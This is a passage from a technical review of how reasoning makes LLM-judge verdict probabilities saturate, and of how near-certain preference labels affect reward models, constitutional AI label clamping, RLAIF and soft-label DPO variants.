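Training may still make the problem worse. On visual mathematics problems, Welch and colleagues measured a ranking score of 0.432 for the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B without reasoning and 0.219 when they prompted it to reason. A version trained to reason scored 0.011, barely better than chance, although it answered far more questions correctly. The two versions also write different reasoning, so overconfidence from training may not explain the gap between 0.219 and 0.011.

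Reasoning models can nonetheless be good at expressing doubt in words. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. The reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of 36 cases, and it became more accurate as the reasoning went on. A model can therefore have useful information about its own doubt that the probability of its answer token doesn't show.

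To separate the effect of training from that of the rationale, researchers would need to have a pretrained model and its tuned version label the same pairs with and without reasoning. If training is the main cause, the tuned model's labels should be near 0 or 1 even without reasoning. If the answer stated in the rationale is the main cause, the pretrained model's labels should also be near 0 or 1 once it writes a rationale.

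## How much information is lost, and is the certainty deserved?

When a judge reasons before its verdict, its verdict probabilities can lose nearly all their variation, and they are usually higher than its actual accuracy. Judges that answer immediately are often overconfident too, so reasoning is only part of the cause. How much information is lost also depends on whether the tiny remaining differences still track how close each comparison is. If close comparisons get 0.999 and easy ones get 0.99999, the probabilities are far too high but still distinguish close comparisons from easy ones.

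### How far the probabilities narrow

Wang and colleagues tested four judges with and without a brief rationale: GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, a small model built for judging. They used RewardBench and MT-Bench, which has human votes on 1,814 pairs of chatbot answers. The judges worked in three formats. In pointwise scoring, the judge scores one response at a time from 1 to 9. In pairwise scoring, it scores two responses shown together. In pairwise ranking, it names the better of the two, as in RLAIF.

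The table gives the average standard deviation of the judge's probability distribution over answers, first without a rationale and then with one. Answers run from 0 to 1 in every format, so a standard deviation of 0 means complete certainty and the maximum is 0.5.

| Judge | Format | RewardBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Pointwise scoring | 0.103 → 0.039 | 0.116 → 0.041 |
| GPT-4o | Pairwise scoring | 0.066 → 0.042 | 0.064 → 0.038 |
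| GPT-4o | Pairwise ranking | 0.065 → 0.002 | 0.114 → 0.012 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pointwise scoring | 0.101 → 0.060 | 0.093 → 0.068 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pairwise scoring | 0.106 → 0.054 | 0.092 → 0.047 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pairwise ranking | 0.318 → 0.215 | 0.331 → 0.186 |

In pairwise ranking on RewardBench, the rationale reduced the spread (standard deviation) of GPT-4o's judgments by 97%, but Llama's by only about a third. For a choice between two options, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the chosen option, so the spread can be roughly converted back into probabilities. If every verdict had the same spread, GPT-4o would give its choice a probability of about 0.996 without a rationale and 0.999996 with one. Llama's probability would rise from 0.89 to 0.95.

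Certainty varies between pairs, so GPT-4o's average of 0.065 could also come from a judge that is split 50–50 on 13% of pairs and certain about the rest. With an average of 0.002, at most 0.4% of pairs could be split 50–50.

### Why the mean loses more than the mode

The judge's probabilities can be turned into a score by taking either the mode, which is the most likely score, or the mean, which is the average of all the scores weighted by their probabilities.

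Suppose a judge gives the first response a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and gives the second a 7 with probability 0.9 and an 8 with probability 0.1. The mode is 7 for both, so they tie, but the means are 7.4 and 7.1, so the first response wins on the mean. If a rationale raises the probability of a 7 to 0.999 for both, the means also tie. Dropping the rationale helps the mean more than the mode because the mean uses the small probabilities that the mode ignores.

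The results fit this explanation. In pointwise scoring on RewardBench, dropping the rationale raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean and 1.4 points with the mode. For Llama, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 79.3% with the mean and from 69.6% to 72.2% with the mode. Across the two scoring formats, judges using the mean did better without a rationale in 30 of 40 comparisons.

The three small judges showed the opposite result in pairwise ranking. The table compares GPT-4o and Llama in this format, again without and with a rationale. Squared error is the Brier score when the label is 0 or 1, and lower is better.

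| Judge | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench squared error | MT-Bench accuracy | MT-Bench squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.5 → 88.6% | 0.077 → 0.094 | 85.9 → 87.3% | 0.101 → 0.136 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.6 → 74.2% | 0.214 → 0.187 | 76.5 → 80.0% | 0.135 → 0.126 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two responses at once is harder, so reasoning helps a small judge more than the loss of spread hurts it. Prometheus depended most on its rationale, falling from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench without one. That score is well below chance, probably because Prometheus was trained to explain before choosing. Llama's best RewardBench result in any of these formats was still 79.3%, from direct pointwise scoring.

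On MT-Bench, the rationale made GPT-4o more accurate but increased its squared error. Accuracy counts only the 1,132 pairs on which every human voter agreed. Squared error covers all 1,814 pairs and uses the average vote as the target, so a near-certain label produces a large error when voters are divided. GPT-4o's lowest squared error on MT-Bench, 0.087, came from direct verdicts on a five-step scale from "significantly better" to "significantly worse".

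Wang and colleagues tried only one rationale prompt per format, did not tune it, and did not average over many rationales. They also didn't train anything on the labels, so a worse squared error does not establish that an assistant trained on them would be worse. Their results also don't carry over directly to models with a thinking mode, such as the small Qwen3 judges that Jayarao and colleagues tested.

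### Labels with three values

Averaging over both response orders does not restore the lost detail. On RewardBench, swapping the responses changed GPT-4o's probability by almost the same average amount with a rationale (0.086) as without one (0.087), but the average squared change was 0.083 with a rationale and 0.037 without. For changes between 0 and 1, the average change can equal the average squared change only if every change is exactly 0 or 1. With a rationale, the two averages are nearly equal, so almost every verdict either stayed the same at full confidence or reversed completely.

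After averaging, nearly all of GPT-4o's reasoned labels must therefore lie close to 0, 0.5 or 1. A rough calculation supports this. If 8.6% of pairs get a label of 0.5 and half of those count as correct, an accuracy of 88.6% implies that 7.1% of pairs are confidently wrong. The squared error would then be 0.071 × 1 + 0.086 × 0.25 = 0.093, close to the measured 0.094.

### Are near-certain verdicts right as often as they claim?

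*An Empirical Analysis of Uncertainty in Large Language Model Evaluations* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two prompts that both asked for a verdict and a brief explanation. The default prompt asked for the verdict first, and the alternative asked for the explanation first. Putting the explanation first raised the probability of the verdict token in every experiment.

Xie and colleagues describe this as a reduction in uncertainty and recommend it for making judges more stable. But higher confidence is an improvement only if accuracy rises to match, and their test on new material suggests that it didn't. They wrote questions about the 2024 Olympics and collected 220 pairs of answers, on which human annotators agreed 97% of the time. Six general-purpose judges reasoned before choosing. Their average confidence was between 0.97 and 0.99, while their F1 scores, which combine precision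 and recall, were between 0.53 and 0.68.

PandaLM-7B, a specialized judge that gives its verdict first, had an F1 score of 0.56 and an average confidence of 0.71. It was no better at judging than the others, but its confidence was much closer to its performance. PandaLM is a different model with different training, so giving the verdict first may not be the only reason for the difference.

The best evidence comparing the same model with and without reasoning is still the exam-question study by Fu and colleagues, in which calibration error rose for all seven models on questions where reasoning left the answer unchanged. But over all questions, reasoning worsened the Brier score for four models and improved it for Gemma-2-9B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o (from 0.28 to 0.22 for GPT-4o). A model can become too confident in each answer and still give better probabilities overall, because more of its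 answers are right.

### Direct verdicts are overconfident too

Direct answers are a flawed baseline. Fu and colleagues found calibration errors of 0.11 to 0.31 in answers given before any reasoning. In Xie and colleagues' tests on MT-Bench, Llama2-70B assigned its verdicts an average probability of 0.91 even when the verdict came first.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares GPT-6 with JEV, a judge that returns only a decision and its probabilities. Of JEV's wrong preference verdicts, 12–21% had a confidence of 0.9 or more, compared with 25–41% of GPT-6's. On prose with no reference answer, every language-model judge in the comparison was confident but scored close to chance.

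A direct verdict probability also leaves out information present in the model's internal activations. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters judge whether mathematical solutions were correct, then trained a simple classifier on the models' activations at the point of the verdict. When each method could flag 5% of solutions for review, the classifier caught more of the errors than the verdict probability in all six tests, by a median of 7.4 percentage points.

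Judges built on reasoning models often look better calibrated than ordinary ones. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked 14 models to judge JudgeBench pairs and state their confidence. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a calibration error of 0.12, compared with 0.39 for GPT-4o. (GPT-4o's error was even higher, 0.45, when they used its token probabilities.)

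Most of that difference comes from accuracy. When a judge is overconfident at every confidence level, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 was right 76.9% of the time and GPT-4o 49.7%, so on this assumption both had an average confidence of about 0.89. The absolute calibration errors are probably inflated, though. Several judges scored well below 50% on a two-way choice, one of them only 20%, so the scoring may have counted ties or inconsistent verdicts as wrong.

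*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for longer texts with checkable facts. Reasoning models had lower calibration error, but in a statistical analysis their higher precision accounted for the improvement, and reasoning had no significant separate effect. Yoon and colleagues, however, found that GLM-Z1, a reasoning model, was 7 points less accurate than its non-reasoning counterpart on one set of questions, yet its calibration error was 0.037 lower. Both results may hold, since Yoon and colleagues measured confidence that models expressed in words, and accuracy need not explain the same share of the improvement in every model.

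An overconfident judge can also look well calibrated on an easy test. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) measured the stated confidence of judges that reason first. An 8-billion-parameter judge called J1 had a calibration error of 0.007 on RewardBench but 0.263 on the harder JudgeBench. Radharapu and colleagues explain that judges are right so often on RewardBench that their habitually high confidence happens to match their accuracy. A low calibration error on easy pairs is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on close ones, where a soft label matters most.

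### A bad scale or a lost ranking?

Calibration error and the Brier score test whether the judge's confidence scores are accurate. AUROC is the usual measure of a separate property, whether the judge gives more confidence to verdicts that are more likely to be correct. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

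A judge's probabilities can be badly wrong even when they rank its verdicts correctly by accuracy. Suppose a judge gives 0.999 to its verdicts on close pairs, which are right 80% of the time, and 0.99999 to those on easy pairs, which are right 91% of the time. The log-odds are 6.9 and 11.5, and dividing both by 5 gives the correct probabilities of 0.80 and 0.91. Rescaling that keeps the order doesn't change AUROC or, as Gulati and Wunder point out, which cases a reviewer would check first.

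If the close pairs had received higher numbers than the easy ones, such as 0.99999 against 0.999, no order-preserving rescaling could fix the labels, and if both had received the same number, no rescaling could separate them.

Which failure matters depends on how the labels are used. If someone wants to send the least certain 10% of pairs to a human, the labels only have to rank the pairs correctly by certainty. The scale matters when a reward model is trained on the raw labels, because targets of 0.999 and 0.99999 are practically the same.

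### Does the ranking survive reasoning?

In pointwise scoring on RewardBench, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 13% of pairs after reasoning. The mean scores still favored the better response in 64% of those ties, so the small probabilities left on other scores contained real information. Without a rationale, 17% of pairs tied, and the means were right on 72% of them. For Llama, the means were right on 60% of ties with a rationale and 69% without.

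Wang and colleagues also checked whether the judge's spread was larger on pairs that divided human voters, using 961 MT-Bench pairs with several votes each. For GPT-4o in pairwise ranking with ties allowed, the rank correlation was 0.27 without a rationale and 0.19 with one. Both correlations are weak, but the second is notable because so little spread remains after a rationale. For Llama there was no correlation with or without a rationale.

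The kind of reasoning may matter. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 set-ups on three labeling tasks. Ordinary chat models got better at predicting how much annotators would disagree when a prompt asked them to reason, but models trained to reason by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers got worse.

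In other tests, the verdict probabilities don't provide a useful ranking. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini write an analysis and then a verdict on whether a text supported a claim. On three public benchmarks, at least 99.4% of verdict probabilities were above 0.999. AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance, was 0.52 for general fact-checking, 0.51 for scientific claims and 0.37 for the consistency of summaries. In general fact-checking, 95% of the judge's wrong verdicts had a probability above 0.999.

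The AUROC of 0.37 on summaries suggests that the probability still varied, because a constant would score 0.50. Qi and colleagues conclude instead that saturation had made it constant, leaving no variation for rescaling to use. The tiny differences above 0.999 did carry information, but wrong verdicts tended to get the higher probabilities. The same model ranked its verdicts well on some of the company's own tests. When it judged whether a text had selected relevant job skills, it was right 89% of the time and its AUROC was 0.84. Every judge in the study wrote an analysis first, so these figures can't show how well direct verdicts would have ranked.

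*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares the same model with and without reasoning. It describes a formula that combines six signals to pick out correct answers. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the weight on the answer token's log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on, so higher confidence lowered an answer's score when the model had reasoned. But that weight depends on the other five signals, so the log-probability alone might rank answers differently.

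The losses can be large in tasks other than judging. In the long-form study, reasoning lowered AUROC by 23% but improved calibration error. On pet photographs, Welch and colleagues measured a ranking score of 0.735 for the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B answering directly and 0.086 for the version trained to reason, on a scale where 0 is chance.

One reason the order can become meaningless is that the remaining probability may have little to do with the other verdicts. When Xu made a fact-checking judge answer with a single letter, the most likely alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation marks and word fragments. The other three verdict letters had log-probabilities between −24 and −30, meaning probabilities below one in ten billion. Differences between probabilities this small could easily reflect formatting habits instead of doubt about the evidence.

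Confidence in preference labels has to be comparable across different pairs, so that close comparisons get lower confidence than easy ones. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) suggests that certainty at the final answer is a poor measure of this. It was often the best guide to which of several responses to the same question was correct, though its AUROC was only 0.633. For every model tested, certainty measured over the reasoning or the closing summary was better than certainty at the final answer for ranking different questions by how often the model got them right.

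## What happens to a model trained on near-certain labels?

In theory, a near-certain label trains the reward model to score two responses very far apart, even when they are almost equally good. Reinforcement learning then pushes the assistant hard toward whatever the judge favored. Bai and colleagues saw signs of this in constitutional AI, where near-certain labels from a reasoning judge led to more extreme responses. But there is little direct evidence. Google researchers trained on reasoned labels in their RLAIF study and got a better assistant, and in experiments, soft labels can help or hurt depending on how the training loss uses them.

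### From label to score gap

Let d be the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, so that q, the implied probability of A, is the sigmoid of d. The cross-entropy loss for a label p then simplifies to:

loss = −p × d − log(1 − q)

Its slope with respect to d is q − p. The slope is zero when q equals p, which happens at:

d = log(p / (1 − p))

The target gap is therefore the log-odds of the label. If the label is exactly 1, the slope is q − 1, which is negative at every finite gap, so each training step on that pair widens the gap. The widening slows as the gap grows. At a gap of 4.6, the slope is −0.01, a fiftieth of its size at the start.

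| Label for A | Target gap | Size of the slope when the scores are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 0.50 |
| 1 | no limit | 0.50 |

At the start of training, a near-certain label pushes the scores apart five times as hard as a label of 0.60, and it keeps pushing long after the 0.60 label would have stopped.

The gap between two responses' scores affects how far reinforcement learning shifts the model toward the higher-scoring one. Training usually combines the reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives the ideal result, in which each response's original probability is multiplied by e^(λr) and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. Here r is the response's score, and λ is larger when the penalty is weaker. If p is the labeled probability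 that A is better than B and the scores have reached their target gap, the odds of A over B grow by a factor of (p / (1 − p))^λ. With λ = 1, that factor is 1.5 for a label of 0.60, 4 for 0.80 and 99 for 0.99.

Saturation is harmful because it gives close pairs and clear pairs the same gap. If people would prefer A 60% of the time in one pair and 99% of the time in another, the two factors should be 1.5 and 99. With saturated labels, both are 99 or more. A stronger penalty could cancel a uniform increase in all the gaps, but no penalty can restore the lost difference between the pairs.

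These targets are for a single pair considered alone. A real reward model has to fit many thousands of pairs at once and usually falls well short of the targets.

### Soft, hard and clamped labels in constitutional AI

The best-known test of label confidence is in the original constitutional AI work. Bai and colleagues trained their reward model on the judge's harmlessness labels and 135,296 human-labeled helpfulness comparisons. Crowdworkers then compared the finished assistants in conversation.

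When the judge answered directly, soft labels gave "much better results" than hard ones. Bai and colleagues suspected this was because the soft labels were fairly well calibrated. When the judge reasoned first, a single rationale did not produce a useful soft label, so they tried clamping the probabilities to a fixed range instead. A range of 20–80% improved the results slightly, and 40–60%, which they used for their main results, improved them further. Without clamping, the assistants learned to give more extreme responses.

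Bai and colleagues described these label comparisons but gave no scores for the hard-label or unclamped runs. They listed the label changes alongside others, such as rewriting the principles and using 16 of them instead of one, that "qualitatively" seemed to give better and more varied responses. Readers therefore can't tell how large the benefit of clamping was, or whether a second run would have shown it.

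Bai and colleagues also don't define "extreme". They report that an assistant trained for too long responded too harshly to harmful prompts or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one assistant rejected the idea and then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." Unclamped labels may have caused the same behavior sooner, since larger score gaps put stronger pressure on the model during training, but Bai and colleagues don't connect these examples to any type of label.

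Crowdworkers rated the assistant trained on clamped labels from the reasoning judge slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained on soft labels from the direct judge. The two judges were also different models, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of either the reasoning or the clamping.

### What clamping keeps and what it changes

Clamping moves any probability outside a set range to the nearest limit and leaves the rest unchanged. With a range of 0.4 to 0.6, a label of 0.53 stays at 0.53, while 0.97 and 0.99999 both become 0.6. If every label is close to 0 or 1, the clamped labels show only which response was preferred, because clamping can't restore the difference between a close pair and a clear one.

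The one exception is when the judge sees each pair in both orders. Saturated labels then cluster around 0, 0.5 and 1, and clamping turns them into 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The reward model's training labels therefore still distinguish verdicts that reversed with the order from those that didn't.

For fully saturated labels, clamping is the same as label smoothing, an older technique that replaces 1 with 1 − ε and 0 with ε. Smoothing has a simple interpretation. Suppose each label has a probability ε of being the wrong way round. The expected loss is then:

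(1 − ε) × (loss if A is better) + ε × (loss if B is better)

This is the cross-entropy for a label of 1 − ε, as *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) also notes for a related training method. A clamp at 40–60% therefore treats every verdict as having a 40% chance of being wrong.

That is a pessimistic assumption, since 40% is at the top of the estimated range. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 20–40% of the pairs in modern preference datasets are corrupted or inconsistent. If a saturated judge is right on 80% of pairs, the best single value for its labels is 0.80. The average log loss is 0.50 with labels of 0.80, 0.59 with 0.60 and 0.93 with 0.99. By this measure, either clamp is far better than none, but clamping to 20–80% should work better than 40–60%, whereas Bai and colleagues found that 40–60% worked better.

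The order changes when the judge is less than about 71% accurate, and 0.60 then has a lower log loss than 0.80. In Lee and colleagues' tests, PaLM 2 agreed with human annotators on 69–72% of harmlessness pairs, which is close to that threshold. If the judge in constitutional AI was about as accurate on its training pairs, calibration alone could explain why the narrower range worked at least as well.

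Clamping could also have helped for reasons unrelated to calibration. Bai and colleagues used the same reinforcement-learning settings for every run, so the smaller score gaps from clamping probably weakened the pressure on the assistant and reduced over-training. Clamping would also have shifted the reward model's balance toward helpfulness, because it applied only to the judge's harmlessness labels and not to the human helpfulness labels, which recorded a plain choice. An assistant trained less strongly to be harmless might well give fewer harsh or preachy answers, whatever the quality of the labels.

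### Do the errors average out?

There is a good argument that near-certain labels do little harm. The label p appears in the loss only once, multiplied by d, so the loss is linear in the label. Training on many labels for the same comparison is therefore the same as training on their average.

Suppose a dataset contains many pairs like the earlier example, in which 7 out of 10 rationales favor A. With one randomly sampled rationale per pair, the labels average about 0.70, and the best gap for the reward model is about 0.83, almost the same as a soft label of 0.70 would give.

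Ordinary human preference data usually consists of hard labels, each recording one person's choice but not how close it was, and reward models still learn from it. Zhu and colleagues restate a theorem that the reward model that minimizes the loss on hard labels converges to the true rewards as the number of comparisons grows, with the mix of comparisons held fixed.

Constitutional AI also offers some practical support. Bai and colleagues drew principles at random and let the reward model average over them. They found that this made its scores notably more robust than using a single principle.

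The argument depends on the rationales being sampled at random. With greedy decoding, which Lee and colleagues used, similar pairs may all get labels near 1. Differences in wording may flip some of these labels, but the resulting proportions need not match the judge's actual uncertainty.

Recovering the underlying preference probability from hard labels also depends on having enough similar pairs. A hard label drawn with probability 0.70 has a variance of 0.21, so it takes 84 of them to estimate that probability with a standard error of 0.05. A single accurate soft label provides the same information. Even if saturation does no lasting damage, each saturated label carries much less information.

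Zhu and colleagues give an example of how training on hard labels can fail when there are too few comparisons. They imagine three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. The first response should beat the third 73% of the time, so there is a 27% chance that the single hard label favors the third. Whichever response the label favors, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their learned rewards grows, without limit. If the label favors the third response, an assistant trained to maximize the learned reward would always choose it, even though its true reward is 0. A soft label of 0.73 on that one comparison would have set the gap at 1, the correct value.

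Preference datasets are closer to the case of a single comparison than to the case of a thousand. Constitutional AI had one labeled pair per prompt. A large reward model can apply what it learns from one prompt to similar ones, but it can also memorize individual pairs. Zhu and colleagues note that a reward model's loss on new data can start to rise after one pass through the training set. Lee and colleagues trained their reward models for two to three passes, stopping when the loss and accuracy on the training data leveled off, a rule that does not guard against memorization.

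Zhu and colleagues address this by softening the labels during training. After each pass through the data, they move every label part of the way toward the reward model's prediction. Pairs that the data covers well end up with labels near the true preference, while labels on rarely covered pairs stop pushing the model's scores further apart. In their experiments, this worked better than ordinary training with hard labels.

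Averaging labels across a judge's rationales reduces random errors but leaves the errors that the rationales share. If nearly all of the rationales favor the longer response, the average label will favor it just as strongly, and training on more of these labels will only increase the reward model's confidence that longer responses are better.

### The end-to-end test in RLAIF

Few studies trace the labels' effect on the finished assistant. Lee and colleagues did this for summaries by training two assistants that differed only in the prompt given to the judge. One prompt was short and asked for an immediate verdict, while the other was detailed and asked for a rationale first. The reward models for both assistants learned from soft labels.

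| Measure | Short prompt, no rationale | Detailed prompt with rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Labels' agreement with people | 76.1% | 78.0% |
| Reward model's agreement with people | 77.9% | 74.2% |
| Assistant preferred to the starting model | 63% | 67% |
| Assistant preferred, head to head | 41% | 59% |
| Head to head, adjusted for length | 45% | 55% |

Human evaluators clearly preferred the assistant trained on reasoned labels, though adjusting for length removed almost half of its lead. This result suggests that near-certain labels don't generally ruin a model trained on them.

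The reasoned labels were 1.9 points more accurate than the direct ones, but the reward model trained on them was 3.7 points less accurate. Saturation is a plausible cause, because a reward model trained on soft labels can learn which pairs are close, while one trained on confident mistakes has to fit those mistakes. But Lee and colleagues did not test this, and the detailed prompt may have changed which summaries the judge favored in ways a small reward model would find harder to learn.

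The less accurate reward model produced the better assistant. This can happen because accuracy on a fixed set of pairs depends only on which response scores higher, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gap and on the scores for new responses. Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy may not reflect its effectiveness, and that it should ultimately be judged by the assistant it trains.

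The gain can't be credited to reasoning, because the prompt changed too. The detailed prompt alone had produced most of the rise in the labels' agreement, but Lee and colleagues didn't train an assistant on labels made with that prompt and no rationale. They also trained only one assistant per prompt, and chose the final version of each from four candidates by using an AI judge and manually checking about a dozen examples. Some of the difference could come from that choice. They describe the study as too limited for general conclusions.

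### Soft labels in direct preference optimization

More recent experiments on label confidence mostly use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant on the labeled pairs without a separate reward model. A response's score is instead a constant, β, times the logarithm of the response's current probability under the assistant divided by its probability when training began. *C2-DPO* (2025) notes that the standard DPO loss is cross-entropy with hard labels. The gap between the two responses' scores therefore has no upper limit here either, and because there is no separate reward model, widening it directly changes what the assistant writes.

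*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compares three ways of training on the same judge's labels. A large PaLM 2 model gave its verdict directly, without a rationale, in both response orders. Standard DPO used only the winner. Conservative DPO (cDPO) used the full cross-entropy, so that the gap stops growing at the log-odds of the label. The third method, geometric DPO (GDPO), multiplies the gap by 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the preferred response:

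loss = −log σ((2p − 1) × d)

Here σ is the sigmoid function. For equal β, cDPO and GDPO start with the same update strength on a pair, p − 0.5, but only cDPO has a stopping point. GDPO treats the label's confidence as a weight instead of a target. It counts a pair labeled 0.95 almost fully, gives little weight to one labeled 0.55, and ignores one labeled 0.50.

The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the trained model's response over one from the large PaLM 2 model. The last three rows use plans for everyday tasks, such as going to see a movie.

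| Training data | Hard labels (DPO) | Soft targets (cDPO) | Soft weights (GDPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpfulness | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmlessness | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plans, labels of 0.8 and above removed | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |
| Plans, mostly lower-confidence labels | 82.8% | 73.2% | 84.3% |

Using the labels as weights beat hard labels, which discard the confidence, by about 2 to 3 points in every row. Using them as targets did worse than hard labels in five of the six rows, and by 16 points when the most confident labels were missing. The judge that picked the winners had also labeled the training data, so these figures measure how well each method matched that judge's preferences.

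This seems to contradict constitutional AI, where soft targets were much better than hard labels. The results probably differ because a reward model and an assistant serve different purposes. A reward model needs to predict preferences accurately on unfamiliar responses, because reinforcement learning keeps producing new ones. On a separate test of predicting which response the judge would prefer, cDPO was the best of the three methods on average. DPO was 94.0% accurate on familiar kinds of response, but only 61.6% and 66.3% accurate on pairs that included responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. An assistant has to write the best response it can, and cDPO can keep it too close to the mediocre responses that are common in its training data.

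IPO, a variant of DPO, comes close to testing a 40–60% clamp. According to *C2-DPO*, it amounts to training with a label of σ(1/2), or 0.62, for every pair and a different loss function. In the PaLM 2 experiments, IPO beat DPO by 3.5 to 5 points on summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness, but on plans it won only 56.2% of comparisons, against 83.2% for DPO. The different loss may explain part of the gap on plans, but the gap suggests that low targets for every pair are not a safe default.

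The same work gives a reason not to blame saturation on reasoning alone. In the popular preference datasets, the direct judge's labels were already concentrated between 0.95 and 1. To get enough moderate labels to study, the researchers had to create new pairs of closely matched responses. When one response in a pair is obviously better, there is little doubt for a rationale to remove.

### Confidence as a weight

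Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, give further evidence that confidence is useful as a weight. They trained very small models (125 million and 500 million parameters) on 30% of a set of human preferences and used these models to label the rest. They then trained larger models on those labels, multiplying each pair's loss by 2p − 1, the same factor that GDPO applies to the gap.

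Weighting improved on an earlier method without weights by 0.8 to 7.2 points on average across six combinations of model and training loss. The score is how often a separate reward model rated the trained model's response higher than the one it gave before preference training. Part of the gain must come from better labels, because the earlier method also trained its labelers differently, and in a separate comparison those labelers agreed with people on 55% of pairs, compared with 65% for the new ones.

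Comparisons that keep the labeler fixed are more informative. When Afzali and colleagues weighted each pair by p, which gives every pair a weight of at least 0.5, the average score was 69.4%. When they used 2p − 1, which lowers the weight of the least certain pairs to zero, it was 72.7%. Training on only the 30% of pairs with the most confident labels also beat training on all of them. They ran each experiment once, so small differences may be noise.

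None of these labelers wrote a rationale, and the method would lose most of its value with a labeler that did. Labels of 0.999 and 0.99999 get weights of 0.998 and 0.99998, so every pair counts almost the same. If the labels are averaged over both response orders, pairs whose verdict reversed with the order still get a weight near zero, and the method mainly filters out position bias. Selecting the most confident 30% of pairs could still work, because it needs only their ranking, but the tiny differences in confidence would have to reflect how often the verdicts are right.

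Other methods lose their protection in the same way. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds caution to the loss for pairs with uncertain labels, but when labels are exactly 0 or 1, its loss reduces to standard DPO. Label smoothing, the suggested substitute, again assumes the same error rate for every pair.

### Estimating the doubt during training

If the labels carry no usable confidence, the training method has to get it from somewhere else. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) reviews several attempts. Two of them, cDPO and rDPO, start from an assumed error rate but use it in nearly opposite ways. cDPO can use the rate to smooth hard labels, which lowers the target gap. rDPO estimates the loss that error-free labels would have given. With an error rate of 40%, it multiplies the loss for the recorded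 winner by 3 and subtracts twice the loss for the reverse label. Over many pairs the effects of the errors cancel, but if the error-free labels are themselves hard, the gap again has no limit. This correction makes sense when the doubt comes from labeling mistakes, but much less when the two responses are about equally good.

RE-PO, a method from Cao and colleagues, estimates the confidence in each pair's label by combining the labeler's estimated reliability with the probability that the model in training gives to the recorded winner. Suppose the labeler is right 80% of the time. If the model gives the recorded winner a probability of 0.50, the label keeps a confidence of 0.80, as in ordinary smoothing. If the model gives it 0.95, the confidence rises to 0.99. If the model gives it only 0.05, the confidence falls to 0.17, and training starts to favor the other response. The method then updates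 the labeler's reliability to match the average confidence in its labels, and repeats the process.

RE-PO raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares models' responses to instructions, by up to 7.0 points over the standard versions of four training methods. It doesn't need the judge's probabilities, so it could in principle be applied to saturated labels. But it uses the model's own preferences as evidence, which is risky. An error that the judge makes consistently will look like a reliable pattern, and the model will learn it, while correct labels for unusual pairs may be treated as mistakes.

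### When certainty is justified

Rewards of exactly 0 and 1 do no obvious harm when they are correct. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to solve mathematics problems in three runs that differed only in the source of the reward. One run checked each answer against the answer key. The other two used a 27-billion-parameter judge that estimated the probability that the answer was correct, without writing a rationale. One took the estimate from the judge's ordinary token probabilities, and the other from an added component trained for making decisions. Both used the reward directly, with no preference labels or separate reward model.

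| Reward | Calibration error during training | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 72.2% |
| Random | – | 72.8% |
| Judge's token probabilities | 0.141 | 75.5% |
| Judge's trained component | 0.074 | 76.8% |
| Answer key | – | 76.9% |

The run trained on the answer key received only hard rewards, and no other run beat it. Halving the calibration error of the judge's rewards came with a gain of 1.3 points, which is within the noise (p = 0.16). Agnihotri and Kapoor explain why the benefit might be small. The training method compares eight answers to the same problem, and in 57% of cases all eight were right or all eight were wrong. Even a perfectly calibrated judge would provide almost no training signal in those cases.

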